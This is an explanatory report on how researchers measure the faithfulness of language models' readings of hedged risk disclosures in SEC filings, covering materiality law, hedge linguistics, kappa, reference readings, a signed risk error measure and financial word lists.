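# Measuring how faithfully language models interpret hedged regulatory and financial disclosures

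## Corporate disclosures and why they are hedged

Companies that sell shares or bonds to the public in the United States must file regular reports on their business, finances and risks with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. Anyone can read these reports in the SEC's online database, EDGAR. Much of the text is about the future, which companies describe cautiously: a customer "may" leave, a lawsuit "could" succeed, management "believes" that cash will last the year.

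Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, now do some of the work of reading corporate disclosures. A model can make a company look riskier than its filing does by dropping a "may", or safer by treating an actual loss as hypothetical. Measuring how often each error happens and how large it is requires some knowledge of the documents, the law behind their wording, and how researchers score a model's interpretation.

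### The filings and their parts

The annual report, Form 10-K, is a company's fullest account of itself. The largest companies must file it within 60 days of the end of their financial year, and the smallest within 90. The SEC's rule proposal *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) counts 5,976 companies that filed on domestic forms in 2024, down from 6,996 in 2004. The quarterly report, Form 10-Q, covers each of the first three quarters. It is shorter, its accounts are unaudited, and it updates the annual report's list of risks if they have materially changed. Form 8-K reports single events, such as a merger agreement, the departure of a chief executive or a serious cyberattack, usually within four business days.

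Three parts of the 10-K contain most of the hedged wording. The risk factor section (Item 1A) lists the material risks to the company. In the management discussion (Item 7), managers explain the year's results and known trends, such as why margins fell and whether they expect the fall to continue. The notes to the accounts explain the figures in the financial statements, including sums the company might have to pay in pending lawsuits. Auditors examine the notes along with the accounts, and accounting standards give words such as "probable" a defined meaning there that they lack elsewhere in the filing. The risk factors and management discussion fall under Regulation S-K, which has governed qualitative disclosure since the early 1980s, as the Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K* explains.

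### Materiality and Item 105

A company has to list only material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would likely consider important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold its securities. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. The risk factor section can therefore include unlikely events that would do great harm as well as likely events that would do little, so a risk's inclusion is weak evidence of how probable it is.

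The test also concerns only investors. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 incidents in which AI systems caused harm to the filings of the companies involved. The filings covered the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information ecosystem. A filing's omission of a harm is therefore weak evidence that the harm is absent, even if a model interprets the filing perfectly.

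Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires companies to include a risk factor section discussing the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky, and it discourages listing risks that could apply to any company. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, traces the requirement to 1964 SEC guidance, which advised sellers of "speculative" securities to summarise the main dangers in short paragraphs. The SEC turned the guidance into a rule for all offerings in 1982 and extended it to annual and quarterly reports in 2005.

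Paul Atkins, who voted for that extension as a commissioner and now chairs the SEC, recalled in a February 2026 speech that the commissioners had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night" (*SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*). The section has since become one of the longest in the annual report. In 2020 the SEC amended Item 105 to require a summary whenever the section exceeds fifteen pages. Some companies cut their text to avoid this requirement, but many more kept it and added a summary, and at many large companies the section grew.

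In 2026 the SEC tried to reduce all this, but it has not yet changed Item 105. It announced a review of the whole of Regulation S-K on January 13, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K* (2026). In the February speech, Atkins suggested a shared, separately published list of risks common to most companies, and a shield from liability for companies that leave out widely publicised risks. The May rule proposal would instead let most companies omit risk factors from their 10-K and 10-Q altogether, an exemption that only smaller companies, about 44% of the total, have today. The SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), a fact sheet on the proposal, puts the new share at 80.8% of public companies, which together account for 6.5% of the market value in public hands.

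That group includes some large companies. In a letter opposing the proposal in its current form, the law professor George Georgiev (2026) pointed out that companies with less than five years of reporting history would qualify whatever their size. Georgiev's examples include GE Vernova, an energy company whose publicly held shares were worth $144 billion. A separate proposal of May 5 would let companies replace their 10-Qs with one half-yearly report, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026).

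In September, *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*, from the law firm Hunton, still listed risk factors only as a possible topic of a coming proposal on Regulation S-K. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) noted that many of the year's proposals had not become final rules by November 18. If the May proposal takes effect, new risk factor sections collected for a test will come mostly from the largest companies, plus any others that choose to publish them. Every company would still have to publish a management discussion.

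Other jurisdictions have similar rules. The European Union's Prospectus Regulation of 2017 covers the prospectus, the document a company publishes when it offers securities to the public or lists them on a regulated market. The risk factors in a prospectus must be material and specific to the company or the securities, and the company must judge materiality by how likely each risk is and how much damage it is expected to cause.

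### Why companies write this way

Managers hedge partly because they are uncertain. They do not know whether a drug trial will succeed or a large customer will renew, so "may" accurately describes what they know.

Companies also hedge to limit their legal liability. They can be liable for material misstatements and for half-truths, meaning statements that mislead because of what they leave out. Investors may sue over a flat prediction that fails, or over a risk that the company didn't mention before it materialized. US law also protects forecasts that come with meaningful cautionary statements, which gives companies a reason to attach warnings to anything they say about the future. As a result, Atkins said, companies catalogue "nearly every conceivable contingency" to guard against lawsuits brought with hindsight. He asked whether risk factors serve mainly to inform investors or to defend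 against such suits.

All these motives produce the same words, which makes it hard for a human or machine reader to tell them apart. A company can write "We may lose customers" because its board is currently worried about it, or because a lawyer copied the sentence from last year's filing. The reader has to look for other evidence, such as a named customer, a figure, a date, or a change from the previous year.

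### What a hedge is

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "could" or "we believe". The linguist George Lakoff established the term in a 1973 paper. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) recounts his argument that not every sentence is simply true or false, because categories have blurred edges and hedges make things fuzzier or less fuzzy. In "a tomato is sort of a vegetable", "sort of" blurs the category, while "strictly speaking" would sharpen it. Bruce Fraser, writing in 2010, focused on the speaker, who uses a hedge to signal how committed they are to the truth of a statement. Fraser's sense is more useful for filings, where the doubt is usually about whether something will happen rather than what to call it.

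Several neighbouring things are easy to mistake for hedges:

- Vagueness is a lack of precision. "Revenue fell significantly" is vague about the amount, but the company commits itself fully to the fall.
- Negation denies something. "We have not experienced a data breach" contains no hedge at all. "We do not believe we have experienced a data breach" contains both a negation and a hedge.
- Evasion is a failure to answer. An executive who meets a question about profit margins with praise for the sales team has evaded it, possibly in sentences without a single hedge. An executive who replies that margins "will probably fall" has hedged, and has answered.

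In finance, a company hedges when it offsets a financial exposure, as an airline does by fixing the price of next year's fuel in advance. Both senses of the word can appear in one sentence of a filing, such as "our fuel hedges may not be effective", where the hedges are contracts and "may" is the linguistic hedge. In this report, "hedge" has its linguistic meaning unless the text says otherwise.

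A single hedged passage usually contains several claims, and they differ in strength. Take an invented risk factor:

"We buy a key component from one supplier and have at times experienced delays. If these delays worsen, we may be unable to fill customer orders, which could materially reduce our revenue."

| Wording | Claim | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| "We buy a key component from one supplier" | The company depends on one source today | Full |
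| "have at times experienced delays" | Delays have already happened | Full, though "at times" is vague |
| "If these delays worsen" | Everything that follows depends on worse delays | None; the company gives no likelihood |
| "we may be unable to fill customer orders" | Worse delays might leave orders unfilled | Weak ("may") |
| "which could materially reduce our revenue" | Unfilled orders might cost enough revenue to matter to investors | Weak ("could") |

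Each possibility depends on the one before it, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a well-informed reader puts the chance of worse delays at 30%, the chance that worse delays leave orders unfilled at 50%, and the chance that unfilled orders lead to a material loss at 50%. The chance of a material loss by this route is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%. A reader who sees only the final "could" may well estimate a much higher chance.

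The summary "Supply delays will reduce revenue" overstates the risk because it removes the condition and both hedges. "The company could face supply delays" understates it by presenting delays that have already happened as only possible. Both summaries are fluent and on topic, so a check that looked only for the right subject would pass them.

### How models are used on filings

Language models perform four main tasks on these texts. Classification assigns a passage to a category, such as "legal risk" or "hypothetical". Extraction pulls out particular items, such as the amount of a legal provision or the name of a supplier. Question answering responds to queries such as "Has the company had a data breach?" Summarisation condenses a section into a paragraph or a few bullet points. Errors are easier to see in classification, where the model has to choose a label, than in summarisation, where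 it can drop a condition without leaving any obvious trace.

In a November 2026 study, Allmendinger and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to label passages from 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Each passage consisted of a sentence that mentions AI and the sentences on either side. The model recorded the type of risk, who would suffer the harm, and whether the company described the harm as possible, as having happened elsewhere, or as having happened to the company itself. Of 7,495 passages from risk factor sections, 2,367 disclosed a type of AI risk. The model classed a passage in Meta's January 2026 annual report about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" as a hypothetical security risk. The study's findings depend on thousands of such labels, and people checked only a small sample of them.

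### Human labels, kappa and baselines

Such a check starts with people labelling the same passages by category, which is slow. *GRAB* (Li and Ma, 2025) cites an earlier project that hand-labelled the risks of 122 companies, far below 1% of annual filings. Li and Ma instead generated labels automatically, using a list of 193 risk terms and measures of how important each word is in its sentence. This let them cover 1.61 million sentences from 8,247 annual reports, but a high score on their benchmark means agreement with the automatic labels, which may differ from a careful reader's.

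People also disagree about how much confidence a hedge conveys. Terranova and colleagues asked ten people per language to read hedged answers to factual questions and give the lowest and highest confidence each answer conveyed. The average range in English was about 23 percentage points wide, and some annotators' ranges for the same expression did not overlap. The answers came from a quiz-style dataset, so the figures do not carry over directly to filings, but they suggest that a single "correct" percentage for a hedge will often be too precise.

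Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the labellers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labeller uses each label. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values above 0.8 count as almost perfect agreement.

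Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose a person and a model each label 100 risk passages, and each calls 90 "hypothetical" and 10 "experienced". They both label the same 84 passages hypothetical and the same 4 experienced, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.88. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33, which is poor despite the 88% raw agreement.

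Kappa does not show whether errors lean in one direction, which is a serious limitation here. In the example, the 12 disagreements split evenly. If the model had instead called all 12 "hypothetical" where the person chose "experienced", every error would make the company look safer, yet kappa would be about 0.36, slightly higher than before. Allmendinger and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 between Claude Opus 5.5 and a human coder on 100 passages. That is strong agreement, but the figure combines several kinds of label and does not show which way the remaining errors lean.

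A baseline is the score of a simple method, which shows how much a more elaborate one adds. The simplest such method always gives the most common answer. In the evenly split example, a program that labelled everything "hypothetical" would match the person on 90 passages out of 100, compared with the model's 88, but would miss every harm that had occurred. Simple methods can also come close to elaborate ones on real filings. Li and Ma compared seven ways of sorting risk sentences into five broad classes. The best, a neural method, reached an accuracy of 38%, and a word-counting technique from 2003 reached 37%. The gap was wider on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, where the neural method scored 0.41 and the word-counting technique 0.36. Li and Ma attribute part of the difficulty to boilerplate, which produced spurious categories, and to words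 such as "short" and "term", whose meaning changes between market, credit and accounting contexts.

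## What counts as a faithful reading

A faithful reading of a filing matches the reference reading, the interpretation a tester scores the model against, on how likely an event is, how severe it would be, whether it has already happened, and what it depends on. In the invented sentence "If the regulator rejects our application, we could lose a substantial part of our sales," the word "could" expresses likelihood and "a substantial part" expresses severity. The loss is hypothetical and depends on the regulator's decision. The summary "The company could lose a substantial part of its sales" drops the condition but keeps the rest. "The company could lose some sales if the regulator rejects its application" keeps the condition but understates the severity.

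### Accuracy, confidence and forecasts

A summary can be true and still be unfaithful to its source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare one-sentence summaries with the 500 BBC articles behind them. More than 70% of the machine-written summaries contained something the article did not support. Most of these additions were false, but a few were correct. For example, one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article never gave the year.

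Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions if they make a better summary. In medicine, *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021) rejects unsupported information even when it is correct. This stricter standard suits filings better. Suppose a company writes that a lawsuit "may" succeed, and a model adds from its training data that the company lost. The addition is true and useful, but a reader can no longer tell what the company had disclosed when it filed.

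Faithfulness also differs from a model's confidence in its own answers. A model might be 95% sure that a passage conveys a 30% chance of loss, but only the 30% is its reading of the passage. Most research on models and uncertainty concerns the model's own confidence. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, found 53 publications since 2022 on how models express that confidence in words, and Terranova and colleagues cite evidence that those words often don't track a model's internal confidence. A model with this problem could still interpret a company's "may" correctly.

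A model's prior knowledge can distort its reading of what someone else believes. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed models sentences in which a named person thinks a statement is "likely", "possible" or "doubtful". They asked how likely the person thought the statement was, so its truth should not have mattered. Yet the six best models' answers averaged 7 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger gap than people showed. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. In a related test, *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that models often disputed a speaker's false belief when they should have confirmed that the speaker held it.

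These figures come from 2024 models and trivia statements, so they may not hold for current models reading filings. A current model could plausibly make the same kind of error, though, by giving less weight to warnings from a famous company it treats as sound than to identical warnings from a company it has never encountered.

Forecasting also differs from reading a filing, because a forecaster should use anything that helps, including share prices, news and the record of similar companies. A reader has to report what the company wrote, even if they have good reason to think the company is wrong.

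### Four reference readings

A tester can take the reference reading from the literal text, a legal or accounting definition, the judgement of expert readers, or what later happened. A sentence from a securities lawsuit shows how far these can diverge. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in a share offering that it believed it was complying with the law. Pension funds sued, alleging that it was breaking laws against kickbacks. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) simplified the disputed wording to "we believe we are obeying the law".

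Taken literally, these words commit Omnicare to holding a belief but not to the belief being right. Researchers who label texts this way ask how committed the writer is to the truth of each event. In an example from *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025), a journalist writes that "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers". The journalist is committed to the company having said this, but only the company is committed to the routers being phased out.

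Models from early 2025 were poor at distinguishing a writer's own commitments from those of quoted sources. Murzaku and Rambow scored them on news text with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. The best result was 78.9% for the writer's commitments and 25.3% for those of quoted sources. Many of the errors on quoted sources came from naming the wrong source or missing an event, but in 53 cases the model got the degree of commitment wrong, often by labeling an event as true or probable when nobody had committed to it.

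Legally, Omnicare's sentence can convey more than its literal meaning. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact because it proves wrong. But a reasonable investor may take the sentence to mean that the company made some meaningful legal inquiry and that the opinion fairly fits what the company knew. If Omnicare had never consulted a lawyer, or had ignored its lawyers' contrary advice, the sentence could mislead even if it was literally accurate. A reasonable investor would not expect every lawyer to agree, however. In the Court's example, a company does not mislead investors by omitting a junior attorney's doubts about a practice that six senior colleagues have approved.

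An expert reader, such as a securities analyst, would then estimate whether Omnicare really was complying, using the rest of the filing and knowledge of the industry. Using the later outcome as the reference removes the need for an estimate, because a court eventually decides whether there was a violation. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), the appeals court in the case came close to adopting this reference when it ruled that investors needed only to allege that the opinions were "objectively false". The Supreme Court rejected that approach as an invitation to "Monday morning quarterback" a company's opinions.

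The table applies all four to one question: how likely is it that the company is obeying the law? The analysts' figures are invented.

| Reference | Answer |
|---|---|
| Literal text | No figure; the company believes that it is |
| Legal definition | No figure; the company sincerely believes that it is, after a meaningful inquiry, and the belief fits what it knows |
| Expert readers | One analyst answers 70%, another 85% |
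| Later outcome | 0% if a court finds a violation that existed at the time, 100% if the company was complying |

News sentences show the same gap between literal text and readers' judgement. FactBank, a collection of labelled news reports, records only what the wording establishes. In *Did It Happen?*, de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012) asked ordinary American readers, ten per sentence, whether the events in 642 FactBank sentences had happened or would happen. At least six of the ten agreed on 500 sentences. FactBank labels the event as unknown in 156 of these, but the readers were certain that it was real in 94 of the 156. For example, when a sentence reported a finance chief's resignation with "the company said", all ten readers accepted that it had happened.

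Readers also interpreted the same hedge differently in different sentences. All ten thought it possible that people who "could become hostages" would become hostages, but six of ten chose "unknown" for a sentence in which Iraq "could start hostilities". De Marneffe and colleagues concluded that about a quarter of the 642 sentences had no single correct label. The text-only labels were easier to reproduce. FactBank's annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.81, while the ordinary readers reached 0.53 on a version of kappa for larger groups. Financial experts might agree more closely than these readers did, but a tester should expect some disagreement among them too.

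### The argument for keeping hedges

Each of the four references can be defended, but there is a general argument that a faithful reader may not drop a hedge:

1. To read a text faithfully is to report what its writer commits to.
2. A hedge is part of what the writer commits to.
3. A faithful reader must therefore keep the hedge.

In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk describe assertion as an act in which speakers commit to a proposition, so an accurate report of an assertion has to get the commitment right. Someone who only wants the best estimate of a company's risk could reject this requirement, because they want an analysis, for which a faithful reading is one input.

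The premise about hedges rests on how they work in ordinary language. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) ranks statements by how much commitment they carry, which is full for a plain statement, partial for "must" and trivial for "might". "Revenue will fall" and "revenue might fall" concern the same event, but a company that writes the second has promised almost nothing. According to van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony*, a hedge changes what a hearer is entitled to believe and reduces the speaker's responsibility. The Supreme Court likewise assumed that investors distinguish "we believe X is true" from "X is true".

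A faithful reading must keep the effect of the hedge, but not necessarily the exact word. "Might lose customers" is a fair paraphrase of "may lose customers". A faithful reading also must not add hedges, since "the company may have lost a customer" misreports a loss the company has admitted. Some tests already work this way. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) lists questions for grading summaries, including whether a summary omits words such as "may" and so overstates a conclusion. In medicine, *Possible or Definite?* (2026) measures how often models shift a diagnosis towards certainty and, separately, how often they add hedging the doctor did not use.

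One objection is that a hedge inserted by lawyers may convey nothing about likelihood. Ulmer and colleagues review evidence that speakers also hedge to be polite, to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong, and because the consequences are serious. If a lawyer puts "may" in front of every risk, readers cannot use the word to tell probable risks from remote ones.

Many filings do contain uninformative hedges, but a lawyer who adds "may" still reduces the company's commitment on purpose. The Supreme Court suggested that such phrases could matter more in a securities filing, because investors expect lawyers to have chosen the words carefully. Deleting an uninformative "may" turns a statement with no stated likelihood into a prediction that nobody made, and the sentence becomes no more informative. Because some hedges are uninformative, however, a tester cannot always attach a number to them.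 The right reference answer for a generic warning may be "no likelihood stated", in which case a model that answers "30%" has invented a figure.

The other objection is that experts discount these hedges. An analyst who has read "we may face increased competition" in a hundred filings might ignore it or treat the competition as a fact. If experts are the reference, a model that does the same would seem to be reading well.

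Experts discount a hedge by combining it with other evidence, such as last year's wording or the situation of competitors. If a summary has removed the hedge, they can't tell a warning from an admission and may discount the wrong thing. The Supreme Court's reasonable investor also reads each statement in light of the surrounding text, "including hedges, disclaimers, and apparently conflicting information". A model can serve such a reader by reporting the company's wording separately from its own assessment, as in "The company warns that competition may increase; its two main rivals have already cut prices."

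The objection is stronger when experts always discount a phrase in the same way. That shared convention becomes part of what the phrase means, so a model that sticks to the dictionary misreads it. A sensible tester would therefore start from the literal commitment, apply a legal or accounting definition where one exists, and use expert readers to identify what context and convention add. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses another standard, under which a summary is faithful if it leads to the same investment decision as the source.

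Keeping the hedge is necessary for a faithful reading but does not guarantee one. A summary could repeat "we believe we are obeying the law" word for word but leave out the next sentence, in which the company discloses a federal investigation.

### Later outcomes as the reference

Outcomes look attractive because nobody has to settle what "may" means. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction*, collected them automatically from companies' own filings, in three steps:

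1. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash model takes the risk factor section of a filing and writes a yes-or-no question about a specific event with a deadline. One question is whether the betting company DraftKings will disclose by June 30, 2025 that a state ban has ended its operations in any state.
2. A search retrieves relevant passages from filings that the company made after the original one and before the deadline.
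3. Gemini labels the question 1 if those passages disclose that the event occurred, and 0 if they do not.

This produced 6,109 questions about 1,953 companies. Turtel and colleagues used 5,609 of them to train Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, to state the probability of a "yes". They kept the 500 questions from the latest filings for testing. The answer to about a third of these was "yes".

They scored the forecasts mainly with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. They also measured calibration error, the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred.

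| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.1979 | 0.0287 |
| GPT-5 | 0.1986 | 0.0812 |
| Same probability for every question | 0.2238 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.2381 | 0.1419 |

Training clearly improved the small model, especially its calibration. Its Brier score is 0.0007 better than that of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, which is a negligible difference with 500 questions. The small model did best on legal and regulatory events, with a score of 0.1091. On revenue and sales it scored 0.2527, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time.

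These forecasting results are little evidence of how well any of the models read hedges. The forecasters received a summary of each risk factor section instead of its wording, so some hedges may have been lost before forecasting began. The questions also contain details that the companies never wrote, such as deadlines, which risk factors rarely have. One question is whether the chip technology company Ceva will announce or expand a share buyback, which is not a harm. Turtel and colleagues also point out that the labels record whether a company disclosed an event, not whether it occurred. A company that suffers a loss without disclosing it is therefore labeled as if the loss had not happened.

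Even with perfect labels, scoring models against outcomes can reward a less faithful reading. Suppose a company writes "we may lose our largest customer", and expert readers agree that the passage conveys a chance of about 30%. One model answers 0.3, and another answers 0.9 because it also draws on news that the customer is close to bankruptcy. If the customer then leaves, the first model's Brier score for this case is 0.49 and the second's is 0.01. The second model made the better forecast, but its answer was 0.6 too high as a reading of the passage.

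Averaging over thousands of passages does not solve this. If companies use "may" for events that happen 5% of the time, a model trained on outcomes will learn to answer 5%, regardless of what the companies committed to or what investors understood. Outcomes are still useful for judging the companies, for instance to check whether the risks they call remote are rare.

### The signed risk error

Given a reference probability, a tester can measure the size and direction of a model's error. The simplest measure is the model's probability minus the reference probability, p_m − p_r, which is positive when the model treats a claim as more certain than it should. Depending on the claim, a positive error can make the company look riskier, as with a lost contract, or safer, as with rising profits.

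To put both on one scale, consider the probability of the bad result in each case. For an adverse claim this is simply p, so the error in risk is p_m − p_r. For a favourable claim the bad result is that the claim fails, which has probability 1 − p. The error in risk is then (1 − p_m) − (1 − p_r), which simplifies to −(p_m − p_r). One formula covers both cases:

signed risk error = s × (p_m − p_r)

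Here s is the polarity of the claim, +1 if the claim is adverse to the company and −1 if it is favourable. The result is positive if the model overstated the risk and negative if it understated it.

In an invented example, a company warns that it "may lose a major contract". The reference value for this claim is 0.3, and the model's is 0.7. The company also "expects" its profit margin to improve, for which the reference value is 0.6 and the model's is 0.9.

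| Claim | Polarity | Model | Reference | Excess certainty | Signed risk error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a major contract | +1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Higher profit margin | −1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Mean | | | | +0.35 | +0.05 |

The model was too certain both times, by 0.35 on average, but its mean risk error is only 0.05 because it exaggerated a danger and a hope in the same filing, and the two errors nearly cancelled. Someone who saw only the mean risk error would think the model nearly unbiased. Dropping hedges can therefore overstate some risks and understate others. Omnicare's sentence, for example, is a favourable claim, so shortening it to "the company obeys the law" would make the company look safer.

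When a hedge supports only a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.4, a tester can count any answer inside the range as correct and measure the error of any other answer from the nearest edge. For an adverse claim, an answer of 0.7 would then have an error of +0.3. The formula does not apply when the text supports no probability at all. It also covers only likelihood, so errors about severity, status and conditions need separate scores.

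The mean signed risk error depends heavily on which passages the tester chooses. If a model adds the same excess certainty d to every claim, and a share a of the claims are adverse, the mean is d × (2a − 1). With d at 0.35, a test in which 90% of the claims are adverse, as might be true of risk factor sections, gives +0.28. A test built from optimistic forecasts, with only 30% adverse claims, gives −0.14. The model adds the same excess certainty in both tests, so a tester should report adverse and favourable claims separately.

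## Ordinary words with a financial meaning

The signed risk error assumes that the model and the reference use each word in the same sense. This assumption can fail in filings because accountants and lawyers have given everyday words narrower meanings. A liability is a drawback in ordinary speech, but in accounting it is any obligation to pay or deliver something, including wages due next week, so a reader who applies the everyday sense overestimates the company's risk. Other terms are more serious than they sound. For example, a company that has "restated" its earnings has usually corrected an error in accounts already published.

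Finance researchers met this problem long before they had language models, when they measured the tone of filings by counting words.

### Loughran and McDonald's word lists

A common tool for this work was the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary, which includes a list of 2,005 negative words developed for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested that list on annual reports. They started with 121,217 10-Ks from 1994 to 2008 and kept 50,115, from 8,341 companies. Most of the filings they dropped had no match in a database of share prices, often because they came from property partnerships or asset-backed trusts. They also removed tables and exhibits, which contain standard text, such as the chief executive's certification, that includes words like "untrue" and "fraud". They examined 2.5 billion words.

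Loughran and McDonald added inflected forms to the Harvard list, such as "accidents" for "accident", and found that 73.8% of its negative word counts came from words that are not usually negative in finance. Seven words ("tax", "costs", "loss", "capital", "cost", "expense" and "expenses") made up more than a quarter of the total, and only "loss" is usually negative in finance. "Vice" counted as negative whenever a filing named a vice-president. They did not label individual sentences, so the 73.8% depends on their judgement of how filings typically use each word.

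Words like "tax" appear in almost every filing, so counting them as negative mostly adds noise. Industry words are worse because they make whole industries look pessimistic. "Mine" accounted for over a quarter of the words counted as negative in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines. "Cancer" was the tenth most common such word among drug companies, and "capital" was by far the most common among banks. A researcher who linked "negative" filings to a financial outcome might really have linked mining or banking to it.

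The Harvard list also wrongly omitted "restated", "litigation", "misstatement" and "felony". Loughran and McDonald built six replacement lists. For the negative, positive, uncertainty and litigious lists, they examined every word that appeared in at least 5% of filings. They deliberately made these lists long so that managers would find the words hard to avoid. The lists of strong and weak modal words are much shorter and extend categories from a 1999 textbook on academic writing.

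They then tested whether the proportion of a filing's words that came from each list was associated with the company's stock return, relative to the market, over the four days from filing, and with the stock's volatility over the following year. The t-statistics below show how reliable each association is. A value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance.

| List | Words | Examples | Return (t) | Volatility (t) |
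|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard negative | 4,187 | tax, mine, cancer | −1.35 | 8.59 |
| Negative | 2,337 | restated, litigation, felony | −2.64 | 12.59 |
| Positive | 353 | achieve, efficient, profitable | −1.18 | 3.47 |
| Uncertainty | 285 | approximate, contingency, depend | −4.13 | 8.34 |
| Litigious | 731 | claimant, testimony, tort | 1.17 | −0.23 |
| Strong modal | 19 | always, must, will | −3.82 | 12.32 |
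| Weak modal | 27 | could, might, possibly | −2.43 | 8.58 |

The new negative list had a reliable link to returns, unlike the Harvard list, but the effect was small. A filing with one standard deviation more negative words had a return about 0.11 percentage points lower, and a trading strategy based on the lists earned no significant profit.

The two lists of modal words matter most here because weak modals such as "could" are hedges, unlike strong ones such as "will". Yet higher counts of words from either list were associated with lower returns and higher volatility. These counts may help identify companies in an unsettled position, but their association with share prices doesn't distinguish hedged statements from firm ones.

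Negative words in 10-Ks were also associated with better-than-expected earnings in the following months, whereas earlier research had found the reverse for news stories. Loughran and McDonald suggest that managers may have been trying to lower expectations.

A few common words dominate any simple count. "Loss" appeared 1.79 million times in the sample and "aggravates" only ten times. Loughran and McDonald therefore also tried giving each word in a filing a weight:

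w = (1 + ln n) / (1 + ln a) × ln(N / d)

Here n is how often the word appears in the filing, a is the average word count in that filing, N is the number of filings in the sample, and d is the number that contain the word. The first part reduces the effect of repetition, so a word used 100 times counts 5.6 times as much as a word used once. The second part reduces the effect of words that appear in nearly every filing. It is about 0.1 for a word in 90% of filings and 8.5 for a word in ten of the 50,115.

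With these weights, the Harvard list explained returns as well as the new negative list did, because "tax" and "cost" now had little weight. But weighting does not correct the sense assigned to a word, and it also reduces the weight of "loss", which really is bad news. Loughran and McDonald still recommended their own list, to avoid the industry words.

Researchers still use the lists. *How Much of a 10-K Matters?* (2026) uses them as a baseline, and *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (2026) describes a later version with a seventh category, "constraining".

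### What word counts leave out

Word counts handle negation badly. Loughran and McDonald allowed for it only with positive words, checking the three words before each one for "no", "not", "never" and three similar terms, which catches "did not benefit". They ignored negated negative words because they did not expect companies to write "not terrible earnings". But filings contain many routine denials, and "We recorded no impairment" and "We recorded an impairment" add the same number of negative words to the count.

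Positive words can also describe somebody else's success. In a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Is Positive Sentiment in Corporate Annual Reports Informative?*, the finance researchers Mehran Azimi and Anup Agrawal quote a 10-K warning that competitors "may achieve greater acceptance in the marketplace than our company". "Achieve" is on the positive list, but the sentence is bad news for the company. Azimi and Agrawal put the accuracy of word counts at about 45%, compared with 90% for a neural network they trained on 8,000 hand-labelled sentences.

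The surrounding topic also matters. In a preliminary draft, *Understanding Sentiment Through Context*, Crowley and Wong (2021) split 35,362 management discussions into short phrases and sorted these by meaning into 131 groups. After reading samples, they expected 31 groups to be negative, but only 14 of those were associated with a higher count of negative words. They also related each group's tone to share returns around the filing date. Positive and negative words had the expected effects on returns in 13 groups and the opposite effects in 12.

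Word use also changes over time. Zheng, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts*, measured this with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar numbers. They computed new embeddings for each year and scored every word on Loughran and McDonald's positive and negative lists:

intensity = cos(word, centre of its own list) − cos(word, centre of the opposite list)

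Cosine similarity, written cos, is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. A negative word therefore becomes less intense as the words around it become more like those around positive words.

Between 1997 and 2018, negative words in annual reports lost intensity relative to the same words in news stories. They also lost intensity relative to earnings calls, for which the data begin in 2003. Positive words showed no significant difference in trend. From 1997 to 2018, the share of negative words in annual reports rose by 85%, and the share of sentences that mixed positive and negative words roughly doubled.

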